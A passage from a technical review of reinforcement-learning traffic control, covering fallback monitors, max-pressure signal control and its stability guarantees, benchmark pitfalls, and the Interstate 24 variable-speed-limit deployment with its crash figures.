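Hamadanian and colleagues found similar results for video streaming, where an agent picks the picture quality of each four-second piece of video. The simulation switched among five groups of users with different connections. Separate policies did about as well as policies that knew the group in advance, and they beat a simple conventional rule. A single policy did worse than that rule.

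### A monitor and a fallback controller

An agent that explores will sometimes make bad decisions, and in a queue their effects can compound. In the server simulation, once queues grew long enough, every request took more than 300 milliseconds. Any timeout then duplicated every request, which added more load. The queues could recover only if the agent stopped all duplicates, but they kept growing while it was trying to learn this. It kept reaching new states and never spent long enough in any of them to learn. In some runs, queues passed tens of thousands of requests.

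Hamadanian and colleagues added a monitor that gives control to a simple, trusted rule when conditions become unsafe. If any server's queue passed 50 requests, this fallback rule took over and stopped all duplicate requests. The agent got control back only when every queue had fallen below 3. The wide gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching. Without the monitor, delays could reach ten times the worst delays with it.

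Each part of the system has a plausible equivalent on the road.

| Part | Server simulation | Possible version at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Arrival rate and job size | Arrivals, turning shares and vehicles leaving per second of green |
| Stored policies | One per workload | One per traffic pattern |
| Monitor | Any queue above 50 requests | A queue reaching most of the way to the previous junction |
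| Fallback | Stop duplicating requests | Actuated or fixed-time signals |

The fallback would be less effective on a road. Stopping duplicates removed the cause of the overload, so the servers could clear their queues. If more vehicles arrive than a junction can handle, queues will grow under any controller. The monitor might then keep the fallback running for the whole peak, and the agent would never learn to manage heavy traffic.

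The video-streaming study avoided this problem by at first letting its agent control only low-risk decisions, when the viewer's device had plenty of video stored, while a conventional rule made the rest. The program understated the amount of stored video to give the agent experience of risky situations, and the agent gradually took over riskier decisions as training went on. This worked because stored video rises and falls simply and predictably. It would be harder to pretend that a queue at a junction is longer than it is, because long queues block turning lanes and the previous signal, so a traffic simulator is a more practical place to practise.

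The choice of fallback also depends on what has gone wrong. Actuated and max-pressure control need detectors, so a fixed-time plan is a safer fallback when the detectors have failed.

### What exploring costs on a live road

A bad action in a simulator wastes only computing time, but on a road it delays drivers, and the delay depends strongly on how busy the junction is.

At one hypothetical junction, the best policy holds each green for 50 seconds, with two seconds of yellow at each change. An untrained agent that must hold each green for at least ten seconds, and then chooses at random every five seconds whether to keep or change the phase, would hold each green for about 15 seconds on average. The extra yellow time alone would cut capacity by about 8%.

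The surge in the earlier example caused 2,500 vehicle-minutes of delay at a junction with a capacity of 2,000 vehicles an hour. With this agent, the same surge would cause about 22,000, and the queue would take more than four hours to clear afterwards instead of 30 minutes. The estimate leaves out green time given to empty roads, so the actual delay would probably be higher. In light traffic the same behaviour would cause only short delays, but the agent would learn little about congestion.

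Exploration also takes a long time. A two-hour morning peak provides 1,440 decisions, so collecting 728,000 in that pattern alone would take about 500 weekdays, or two years. If many similar junctions shared one policy, they would collect data faster but expose more drivers to exploration at the same time.

Switching to a stored policy after a false alarm does limited harm, because the controller can switch back when the evidence changes, but exploring after a false alarm can cause hours of needless delay. A sensible design would therefore require stronger evidence, meaning a higher alarm threshold, before exploring than before switching.

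### Forgetting on purpose

A controller can adapt without detecting changes by deliberately forgetting what it has learned. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where an agent controls a single system that may change at any moment. After a change, old estimates mislead the agent most in states it no longer visits, because ordinary training never corrects them there.

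At each training step, their method picks states at random from all the possible ones and moves their values slightly towards a baseline, b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η b

The forgetting rate η is between 0 and 1. With η at 0.01 and a baseline of 0, a value of 100 falls to about 37 after 100 forgetting updates. Ordinary training keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits often, so those values stay accurate. For a deep network, the method adds a term to the training loss that pulls values toward the baseline in the same way.

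Forgetting helps when the old estimate is further from the truth than the baseline. Suppose an estimate was wrong by 5 when the agent last updated it, and the true value can drift by 0.5 per step. After 100 steps, the estimate could be wrong by 55. In that case, forgetting is better if the baseline is wrong by 40, but worse if it is wrong by 70. These errors are unknown to the agent, so Störck and colleagues use an intermediate forgetting rate.

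The baseline can also restart exploration if it is higher than the values the agent normally earns, because neglected states then gradually look more attractive. In one test, a simulated car with a weakening engine had to climb a hill by rocking back and forth. An ordinary deep Q-network increasingly overestimated the states near the top, while the version with forgetting tried new routes and nearly always reached the goal. If a traffic signal's reward is minus the number of queued vehicles, a baseline of zero would have the same effect.

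The forgetting method outperformed both its underlying algorithm (a deep Q-network or SAC) and periodic resets in all six changing environments. PPO, which already discards old data, had the best score in three of the six but failed in another. The forgetting method had the best average rank, but its lead was not statistically significant.

This method is a questionable choice for traffic signals for two reasons. Traffic patterns recur, so a controller that forgot its morning-peak values overnight would have to relearn them every day. The method also needs realistic random states, but most random combinations of queue and density readings would never occur on a road. It seems better suited to slow, permanent change, such as steady growth in demand.

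### Staying safe while remembering

A live controller also has limits that it must respect at all times, such as a maximum wait at a red light. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents can keep to such limits while adapting to change and remembering old skills. They built three benchmarks with simulated robots:

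- a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant", each with a speed limit, which lost and regained legs every million steps
- a robot arm that closed a tap, pushed a button and closed a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug in its way.

They compared eight algorithms, most of them versions of PPO, with five runs each. The table shows some of the results for the two-legged runner. Forgetting is the reward lost when an earlier condition returned, as a fraction of the reward gained by training. The safety cost counts steps above the speed limit.

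| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC, which protects important weights | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| CPO, which limits the safety cost at each update | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| CPPO-PID, which adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| Safe EWC, which adds a fixed penalty to PPO with EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

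Methods that protected old skills often broke the speed limit, and CPO, which respected it far more often, forgot the most. Coursey and colleagues conclude that safety and remembering are in tension, and that existing methods generally fail to achieve both. Not every method showed this conflict, however. CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO did, and Safe EWC did well on both measures but earned somewhat less reward.

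That drawback was clearer with the robot arm. CPO completed 85% of its tasks but had a burst of accidents with the mug when the task changed from the tap to the button. The mug was just as easy to tip over in both tasks, and the burst recurred when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided the bursts but completed only 14% of its tasks. The most cautious method, CPPO-PID, completed 1%.

For signals, the bursts matter most. An agent that keeps waiting times within limits for months could exceed the same limits just after a bypass opens. Coursey and colleagues recommend that future methods store safety behaviour explicitly. At a junction, the simplest way to do this is to keep limits such as the maximum red time outside the neural network, in a fixed rule that training can't alter.

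The benchmarks were easier than real traffic in that the agents knew when each task began. They also treated safety as an average cost to keep low, while rules against conflicting greens allow no violations. The speed limit made weak agents look safe. One method that barely learned to run had a low safety cost because it was slow, whereas a signal controller that learned badly would make drivers wait longer.

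### Limiting actions when change outruns learning

If a controller can predict that a change will be too large to adapt to in time, it can become more cautious before the change arrives. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a measure for this that compares change time with learning time as a safety test.

One neural network summarises recent traffic as a point in an abstract space, and a second forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the two points, A, measures how much the controller will need to adapt to the coming change. C estimates how large a change the controller can handle, based on the changes during training after which unsafe events soon became rare again. The ratio ρ = A/C is above 1 when the required adaptation exceeds what the controller has managed before.

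When that happens, the controller allows only actions with a lower predicted risk. The new limit is

τ = τ₀ − λ (ρ − 1)

where τ₀ is the normal limit and λ sets how sharply it falls. Suppose A is 3, C is 2, the normal limit is 0.30 and λ is 0.2. The ratio is then 1.5 and the limit falls to 0.20, so the controller would reject an action with a risk of 0.25 that it would normally allow. It replaces a rejected action with the least risky one allowed, or with a fallback if none is allowed. The ratio can also add a penalty for risky actions to the training reward.

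Tomashevskiy tested this with a deep Q-network that drove a simulated car merging onto a motorway. The density, speed and aggressiveness of the surrounding traffic changed at random. The table shows the percentage of steps with a collision or a dangerously small gap, averaged over ten runs.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step period | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
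|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Action limits only | 5.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Both | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

All three protected versions had fewer unsafe steps than the unprotected one. Limiting actions worked better than the penalty on every measure, and combining the two helped only in the first period.

The experiment is weak evidence for the ratio itself. Traffic conditions changed every two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others, and the results can't isolate recovery from a single change. The test also didn't include a version with the same action limits at a constant strictness, so blocking risky actions without any forecast might have worked as well. Tomashevskiy did not report how well the car completed its merges, so some of the safety gain may have come from driving too cautiously.

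The idea would be easier to test at a junction, where the forecast could come from the published finishing time of an event such as a football match. The controller could switch to an actuated plan before the crowd leaves if it has never recovered from a surge of that size. The test would need to measure delay as well as safety, because switching to the actuated plan too often would remove the benefit of the learned controller.

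## Are learned controllers more reliable than conventional adaptive signals?

A fallback controller helps only if it is more dependable than the neural network it replaces. Max-pressure control has the strongest claim to dependability among conventional rules, because it is proven to keep queues bounded whenever any controller could. Most learned controllers have no such proof. Some still outperform max-pressure control in simulation, though often by a smaller margin than the headline figures.

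### The max-pressure rule

Tassiulas and Ephremides devised the rule in 1992 to decide which links in a radio network should transmit. Two groups later adapted it to traffic signals independently, one in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012) and the other in a 2013 paper by Varaiya. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, set out Varaiya's version. For vehicles on road l that want to continue onto road m, it calculates a weight:

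w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) × x(m, p)

Here x(l, m) is the number of those vehicles, and r(m, p) is the share of traffic on road m that continues to road p. The sum runs over every road p that follows m, so it measures the queues the vehicles would join next. The pressure of a phase is the sum of w(l, m) × c(l, m) over the movements it serves, where c is the saturation flow, the rate at which a queue discharges on green. At each decision, the signal gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

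Suppose a junction has a north–south phase and a west–east phase, each serving one movement with a saturation flow of 0.5 vehicles per second. Twelve vehicles wait on the north–south road. On the next road, ten vehicles wait to go straight on and two wait to turn. Since 75% of that road's traffic goes straight on and 25% turns, its weighted queue is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The north–south weight is therefore 12 − 8 = 4, and the pressure is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Nine vehicles wait on the west–east road, and the weighted queue on the next road is 2, so the weight is 7 and the pressure is 3.5. West–east gets the green despite its shorter queue, because most vehicles released north–south would join the ten already waiting to go straight on.

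### Why the queues stay bounded

Varaiya proved that max-pressure control keeps the long-run average queue bounded under any average demand that some controller could serve with a little capacity to spare. Max-pressure control does not use the demand as an input.

The argument is simplest for a single junction where vehicles leave the network after crossing. Let 0.15 vehicles per second arrive on the north–south road, where x vehicles are waiting, and 0.2 per second on the west–east road, where y are waiting. At a saturation flow of 0.5 vehicles per second, the roads need green for 30% and 40% of the time, leaving 30% spare.

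1. Measure congestion by V = x² + y². If the signal serves the roads at rates s and u, the expected change in V each second is at most K + 2x(0.15 − s) + 2y(0.2 − u), where K is a constant that reflects random variation.
2. An engineer who knew the demand could split the spare time equally, giving the roads green for 45% and 55% of the time. Each road would then discharge 0.075 vehicles per second more than arrive, so the expected change would be at most K − 0.15(x + y).
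3. Max-pressure control always picks the phase that makes xs + yu as large as possible, so its expected change is at least as favourable as the engineer's.

Long queues therefore tend to shrink. If K is 3, V falls on average whenever more than 20 vehicles are waiting, and the long-run average queue cannot exceed 20. In a network, a vehicle that leaves one queue joins another, and subtracting the downstream queue when calculating the weight accounts for this.

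The published theorem assumes a fixed average demand, but its proof treats each time step separately. The result should therefore still hold if demand changes every minute, provided each new level leaves the same spare capacity. After a surge beyond capacity, the rule starts clearing the queues immediately, without relearning.

Bounded queues are a much weaker goal than low dynamic regret. If the spare time in the example fell from 30% to 3%, the queue bound would rise from 20 vehicles to 200. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) also notes that no traffic model has optimised the max-pressure policy, which leaves room for better control.

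### Where real roads depart from the theorem

The theorem assumes unlimited queue space, which *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (2013) identifies as the strong assumption behind such rules. In practice, vehicles cannot use a green light if the next road is full. The paper scales each queue by its road's capacity, so that every full road exerts the same maximum pressure. Li and Jabari later proved stability for roads of limited length, using a rule that gives more weight to vehicles near the junction and assuming unlimited queues only at the entrances to the network.

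The theorem also assumes known, fixed turning shares and a separate queue for each turn. Drivers detouring around a crash change those shares, and many lanes serve two movements. In a simulation by Al Asif and colleagues, a driver heading for a full left-hand lane blocked everyone behind. The average turning shares made the next road look fairly clear, so the blocked phase could still have a high pressure. The basic rule puts no limit on how long drivers on a quiet side street wait, so some versions add a maximum wait.

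Switching time matters most in practice. In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) simulated one junction where each phase change required three seconds of yellow and two seconds of red in all directions. They then added two seconds for drivers to start moving, and random arrivals.

| Controller | Average delay, basic model (s) | Average delay, start-up time and random arrivals (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, 30-second greens | 0.67 | 0.61 |
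| Max-pressure, at least 5 seconds of green | 1.09 | 40.73 |
| Max-pressure, at least 15 seconds of green | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Max-pressure that allows for switching costs | 1.64 | 1.42 |

If each green lasts five seconds and each change loses seven, the junction moves traffic at most 42% of the time, compared with 68% for 15-second greens. Some later versions of max-pressure control change phase only when there is a clear gain in pressure, and their stability proof holds even with switching losses.

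Al Asif and colleagues tested six versions of max-pressure control on a simulated grid of 64 junctions, with decision intervals from 6 to 24 seconds. The interval strongly affected delay, and the best interval differed between versions. Researchers who compare a learned controller with max-pressure control therefore have to tune both.

### Learned controllers that keep the guarantee

Several learned controllers, including MPLight, use pressure in their reward or inputs. Al Asif and colleagues point out that these controllers do not inherit the guarantee, because the trained network can still choose a phase with low pressure.

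*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* keeps the guarantee by letting the network set the weight between two max-pressure rules but not pick the phase itself. In its controller, Com-MP, one rule uses vehicle counts from detectors and the other uses travel times from connected vehicles. Every 15 seconds, each signal's network chooses a weight α of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The signal rescales both sets of pressures to run from 0 to 1, combines them as (1 − α) × queue pressure + α × travel-time pressure, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

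The stability theorem holds whatever weights the neural network chooses, as long as it does not use future information. Roads inside the traffic network hold a limited number of vehicles, so a bad choice of weight can worsen the expected change in congestion only by a bounded amount. The queues waiting to enter can grow without limit, but both rules count them identically. Poor weights therefore increase the constant K, but long queues still tend to shrink. Queues would stay bounded even if training failed to converge or the neural network lost plasticity, though delays might be long.

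The theorem requires that some permitted controller could serve the demand and that every phase gets a green within a set time, which was 180 seconds in the tests. For the travel-time rule, vehicles must also keep discharging over repeated greens, so the theorem does not cover that rule in gridlock.

The table shows average delay in seconds on two simulated networks based on Chinese cities, with the spread over five random seeds.

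| Controller | Qinzhou, 45 signals | Lianyungang, 28 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Queue-based max-pressure | 193.0 ± 5.3 | 191.9 ± 5.6 |
| Travel-time max-pressure | 178.3 ± 4.6 | 172.2 ± 2.6 |
| Best fixed weight | 175.2 ± 4.3 | Not tested |
| Com-MP trained in Qinzhou | 162.9 ± 3.8 | 167.4 ± 2.8 |
| Com-MP trained in Lianyungang | Not tested | 163.4 ± 3.4 |

Learning to adjust the weight reduced delay by 7% compared with the best fixed weight. After transfer to Lianyungang without retraining, the lead over the travel-time rule was only 2.8%, about the size of the spread. The study did not test actuated signals. It also did not test an unrestricted learned controller, so it does not show how much the restriction reduces performance.

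In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave learning more freedom. They proved the stability of a rule that changes phase only when the gain in pressure passes a threshold, then built practical versions that lack such a proof. According to Al Asif and colleagues, the version without learning cut total delay by about 10% compared with position-weighted max-pressure control, and tuning its parameters with PPO raised the reduction to about 44%.

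### How far published comparisons can be trusted

A weak baseline can produce most of a reported gain. In their main comparison, Su and Deng found an average delay of 0.08 seconds for a deep Q-network and zero for PPO, compared with 1.09 seconds for max-pressure control with a five-second minimum green. Max-pressure control with a 15-second minimum green also had zero delay in the same basic model, so the learned controllers' lead came from the baseline's minimum green. The queue-proportional rule that Alsaqabi presents as current practice in adaptive timing is a similarly doubtful baseline.

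Testing a controller only on its training demand hides a different weakness. If Kwesiga and colleagues had tested their single-pattern controller only on the pattern it was trained on, they would have seen only that it outperformed the actuated signal.

Results also vary between training runs. In LightSim, two out of five runs of A2C, an actor-critic method, failed to converge. Their cumulative rewards were about −640,000, compared with −44,000 for the other three. The average of all five, about −282,000, is far from the result of any single run. If 40% of runs fail, a study has a 60% chance of seeing no failures with one run and a 22% chance with three. A road authority needs to know the failure rate as well as the average. Su and Deng reported the failures and attribute them to LightSim's lack of randomness, since all five runs converged in SUMO, a widely used simulator that models individual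 vehicles.

Different simulators give different delays for the same controller and sometimes rank controllers differently. The same fixed-time plan had an average delay of 0.67 seconds in LightSim and 8.13 in SUMO. On a 16-junction grid, PPO beat the deep Q-network in LightSim and lost to it in SUMO, although the two set-ups also used different readings and rewards. Rankings also depend on the road layout. Su and Deng ran five conventional controllers on networks from six cities, and max-pressure control came first in four. The average rank correlation between cities was 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

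### What shared benchmarks and head-to-head tests found

Researchers built shared benchmarks to address some of these problems. RESCO, released in 2021, tested several learned controllers on the same simulated networks, including ones from Cologne and Ingolstadt. In these tests, earlier methods performed poorly on realistic junction layouts, and independent deep Q-networks often beat more complex designs. LibSignal, a later library, runs the same methods in both SUMO and CityFlow, a faster simulator.

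Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 comparison of controllers under traffic incidents includes four learned controllers from RESCO. The table lists completed trips as well as travel times. Grid travel times are averages over five incident scenarios.

| Controller | Grid, travel time (s) | Grid, trips completed of 1,473 | Ingolstadt, trips completed of 4,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 304 | 1,412 | 3,808 |
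| Max-pressure | 188 | 1,428 | 3,753 |
| Independent deep Q-networks | 250 | 1,365 | 3,802 |
| Independent PPO | 199 | 1,424 | 3,799 |
| MPLight | 177 | 1,440 | 3,701 |
| FMA2C | 228 | 1,427 | 3,856 |
| CoSLight | 207 | 1,430 | 3,432 |
| GNN-MPC | 154 | 1,448 | 3,958 |

Of the five reinforcement-learning methods, only MPLight had shorter travel times than max-pressure control on the grid, and in Ingolstadt MPLight completed fewer trips than any controller except CoSLight. Max-pressure control also completed fewer trips than fixed-time signals in Ingolstadt, where it could not measure much of the queue, so its stability theorem did not help much.

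The methods also differed in consistency. Over 25 paired runs on the grid, the 95% interval for the gap between GNN-MPC and MPLight was 22.6 ± 0.7 seconds. For the gap between GNN-MPC and the deep Q-networks, it was 95.7 ± 58.3 seconds, mostly because the deep Q-networks collapsed when a road closed. These intervals cover variation in traffic but not between training runs.

### Very light and very heavy traffic

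Signal timing makes the most difference when demand is close to capacity. In light traffic, most sensible controllers clear each queue in one green. In severe overload, every approach has a queue, so almost any green moves vehicles at the full rate.

Su and Deng compared a deep Q-network with a fixed-time plan at three demand levels. The fixed-time plan accumulated 1.3 times as much queueing as the deep Q-network at about 70% of capacity, 2.7 times as much at capacity, and 1.4 times as much at 130% of capacity. At 130%, the deep Q-network had shorter queues but served fewer vehicles, 5,769 compared with 6,070 under the fixed-time plan.

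Laval and Zhou (2019), in *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using Machine Learning*, found that heavy congestion also damages training. They simulated a grid of one-lane streets whose edges joined up, so the number of vehicles stayed constant during each training run. Drivers turned at random. All signals shared one neural network, and they compared this network with a rule that serves the longest queue first.

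Networks trained with up to half of the road space occupied roughly matched the benchmark at every density. Above that, the policies got worse as training density rose, and above about 75% they performed very poorly in all traffic. Even a network that started with a good policy got worse when it trained further in congestion.

Laval and Zhou set network weights at random, without training, and about 15% of the resulting policies matched the benchmark. Above 75% occupancy, every policy matched it, including those that performed badly at lower occupancy. When every road has a queue, either choice of green releases vehicles, and the space on the next road limits how many can move. The reward is then almost the same for every action, so the gradient carries little information and training mostly follows noise. Laval and Zhou suggest that this problem, which would make training fail even if demand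 never changed, may explain the limited success of deep reinforcement learning at traffic signals better than non-stationarity does.

Laval and Zhou recommend discarding data from congested periods. This would also stop jams from dominating the training loss, but it conflicts with evidence that controllers handle surges and blockages better after training on them. Both findings can hold if congested data is useful when only some roads are congested, because the choice of green then still determines which queue grows. Laval and Zhou's network had identical short streets and evenly spread traffic, so it had no such differences to learn from. Busy periods also do not always have high occupancy, and the Taoyuan controllers with a shared critic learned well from peak demand.

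Laval and Zhou also trained a neural network on two labelled examples, in which the full approaches got a green light and the others were empty. It beat the longest-queue rule at every density. On a uniform road network, a controller may therefore learn nearly as much from a few obvious cases as from trial and error.

### Where learned control does better

The best evidence for learned control comes from studies with strong baselines, such as the retimed actuated signals that Kwesiga and colleagues used. In the Ingolstadt tests by Nguyen and colleagues, travel times were 35.5 seconds (13%) shorter under GNN-MPC than under max-pressure control (95% interval 11 to 60 seconds), even when both controllers received the upstream queue counts. Vehicles also completed 118 more trips per run under GNN-MPC.

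GNN-MPC learns its traffic model but does not learn a policy by trial and error. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its learned predictions with those of standard queue models, travel times in Ingolstadt rose by 31% to 34%, which suggests that learning caused much of the gain. On the regular grid, the same change added only about three seconds. Learned predictions seem to matter most where short lanes and irregular junctions make traffic hard to model by hand.

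The extra performance requires much more computation than max-pressure control, which needs only a few sums per junction. On a consumer graphics card, GNN-MPC took 6.5 seconds on average to plan each ten-second step in Ingolstadt, and up to 14.7 seconds on the grid. The simulations treated every plan as ready instantly, so they do not show how the controller would perform with late plans.

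## How have learned controllers performed on real roads and networks?

On a real road, plans can arrive late, sensors can fail and drivers can ignore signs. The best-documented test of a learned controller under these conditions involves speed limits rather than signals. On 8 March 2024, a policy trained in a simulator began controlling the electronic speed-limit signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* that the policy made about 35 million decisions in six months, affecting 28 million trips.

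### Speed limits as actions

Variable speed limits slow drivers before they reach a queue, which should reduce sudden braking and rear-end collisions. Road agencies have used them since the 1960s, mostly with fixed rules. On Interstate 24, the signs hang on 67 gantries about half a mile apart, and the road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day.

Each gantry is an agent, and all of them use the same neural network. Every 30 seconds, the network picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for each gantry from five inputs: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the detection point) at the gantry's own radar, the same two measurements for the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. The gantries choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each choice can take account of the limit that drivers will meet next.

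The training method, MARVEL, comes from earlier work by the same team. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, define the reward as

0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

- Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30, and 0 otherwise.
- Safety is positive when limits fall in steps of 10 mph towards a queue. If a limit is more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, the penalty is −2 for every 10 mph of difference.
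- Mobility rises from 0 for stationary traffic to 1 at 70 mph.

Suppose traffic is moving at 25 mph and the next gantry downstream shows 30. Posting 60 gives −10 for adaptability, −6 for safety and 0.25 for mobility, a total of about −3.7. Posting 30 gives a total of about 0.1. None of the terms measures crashes, so any safety benefit depends on drivers responding to a well-timed warning.

### Training on seven simulated miles

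The training simulation covered seven miles with eight active gantries and one busy slip road. Heavy traffic built up a queue in the first hour, then the flow halved so the queue could clear. The researchers had only 5% of simulated drivers obey the speed limits because they expected low compliance in Tennessee. The algorithm was a version of PPO with a shared critic.

One training run took 12.5 hours on a desktop computer. Rewards rose over the first 10,000 steps and then kept fluctuating, so training never strictly converged. The researchers still tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 gantries, where it handled two bottlenecks and higher compliance than in training. A version with an independent critic for each agent often failed to post 30 mph in congestion.

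With 5% compliance, the learned policy cut a measure of sudden speed differences from 0.43 to 0.18, about as much as the rule-based algorithm then running on the road. Both made queues longer. Compared with no control, the longest queue was 1.3 times as long under the learned policy and 1.5 times as long under the rules. In a scenario where every driver complied, the figures were 4.1 and 7.4. The simulator left out two ways speed limits might shorten queues, which are avoiding the loss of capacity that can follow once a queue forms and preventing crashes that would have caused jams.

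An earlier version had a similar trade-off, also in simulation. It reduced speed variation by 32.7% but increased total delay by 5%, according to US DOT's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024).

### Masking and safety guards

US rules allow a speed limit to fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. The training reward discourages larger drops but cannot prevent them, and in simulation the policy broke the rule up to about twice per run on average.

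Invalid-action masking removes forbidden actions before the neural network selects one. Suppose the next gantry downstream shows 40, and the neural network gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 to speed limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mask deletes 60 and 70 and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In simulation, masking removed every violation, with almost no effect on queues or speed variation.

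Three safety guards then adjust the chosen limit:

- Speed matching keeps signs close to actual traffic speeds. If the network picks 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph, the guard normally posts 50. It also lowers a limit of 70 when the road is too densely occupied.
- The maximum-limit guard enforces lower legal limits on some stretches and during roadworks.
- The debounce guard removes brief jumps. If three successive signs would show 30, 60 and 50, it changes the 60 to 50.

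These rules sit outside the network, and the traffic centre's own software checks the limits again before posting them.

### How often the guards intervened

Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. That is about 96% of the decisions 67 gantries would make running continuously, so the system was either off or not recording about 4% of the time. The table shows how often the signs displayed the network's choice, after masking, without further changes.

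| Direction | All gantries, all day | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 87.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 98%" is the most favourable of these. It excludes the gantries with lower legal limits, where the network kept outputting 70 because its training treated all gantries alike. It also includes quiet hours, when the right limit is nearly always 70. In the eastbound peak, the guards changed about one decision in seven, mostly through speed matching. Choices that the mask ruled out don't count as interventions.

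*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports shares of 93.1% and 86.6% for the two peaks in the first seven weeks, almost the same as over six months. This suggests that the policy remained suited to the road between spring and late summer. But a low intervention rate doesn't prove good control, since a policy that merely copied the current traffic speed would also rarely trigger the guards.

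### Crashes, queues and imperfect data

The policy's training included no crashes. Before the launch, the researchers fed the policy live data without letting it control the signs. On 8 January 2024, a crash at about 9:10 a.m. caused an unusual queue, and the policy lowered the speed limits behind it in the normal sequence.

For a larger test, the researchers marked 546 cases of unusual congestion in the radar records for January to June 2024. The learned policy responded within about half a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. Reports took more than nine minutes to reach the traffic centre's database. Some staff began to treat unexpected speed limits as a sign of an incident. The researchers identified the start of each event from the same radar data that the policy used, so the delays are measured from when slow traffic reached a radar, not from the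 crash.

The researchers also measured how often drivers got a correct warning. A driver about to slow below 30 mph should first pass a sign showing 30. On four miles of the road, 276 cameras track individual vehicles, which let the researchers reconstruct typical journeys on 15 weekday mornings.

| Algorithm | Data it used | Data for checking | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
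| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third rows, where the learned policy gave correct warnings 14 percentage points more often. The rule-based algorithm ran in the background without controlling traffic, so its recommendations were based on queues that the learned policy may have influenced. The first row shows how much better a controller can look when it is judged by its own sensors. The radar feed averages readings over 90 seconds, which hides short stops from the policy and from anyone who checks it with the same data. The last row has a milder form of this problem, because the cameras supplied both the input and the data used to check the results.

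The software fills in missing radar readings by interpolation before the network uses them. Where several radars cover one gantry, it uses the most critical reading. These steps should compensate for a single failed unit, but the published results include no test of neighbouring units failing together.

### The crash figures

Variable speed limits first went live on 20 June 2023, under the rule-based algorithm. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before and the year after. They separated crashes near an active sign, meaning one showing a limit below the maximum, from the rest. For the earlier year, they ran recorded radar data through the algorithm to estimate when signs would have been active.

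| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, caused by an earlier one | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but no row in its results table shows that figure. It is probably the difference between a 14% fall and a 12% rise. Total crashes stayed level while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

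These figures are weak evidence about the effect of learning. The learned policy ran for only the last 15 weeks of the second year, and the rule-based algorithm ran for the other 72%. Conventional systems have also had gains of this size. The 2024 paper cites a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18% after variable speed limits were introduced.

US DOT's later summary, *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), covers a longer period, from two and a half years before the launch to a year and a half after it, up to the end of 2024. It repeats the 14% and 50% reductions with the same monthly counts, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It also gives a broader count, in which primary crashes fell by 7%, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, and rear-end collisions by 10%. Traffic grew by 8% with almost no change in average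 travel time. US DOT puts the benefits at 4.98 times the costs, mostly from less delay and fewer crashes. Since journeys were no faster, the estimated saving in delay presumably depends on how much the extra traffic would otherwise have slowed the road.

### What before-and-after comparisons leave open

Some of the fall in crashes could be chance. The drop from 18.4 to 15.8 a month is a drop from 221 to 190 over a year. If crashes are independent, that difference of 31 is about one and a half times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real change. The halving of secondary crashes is nearly four times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

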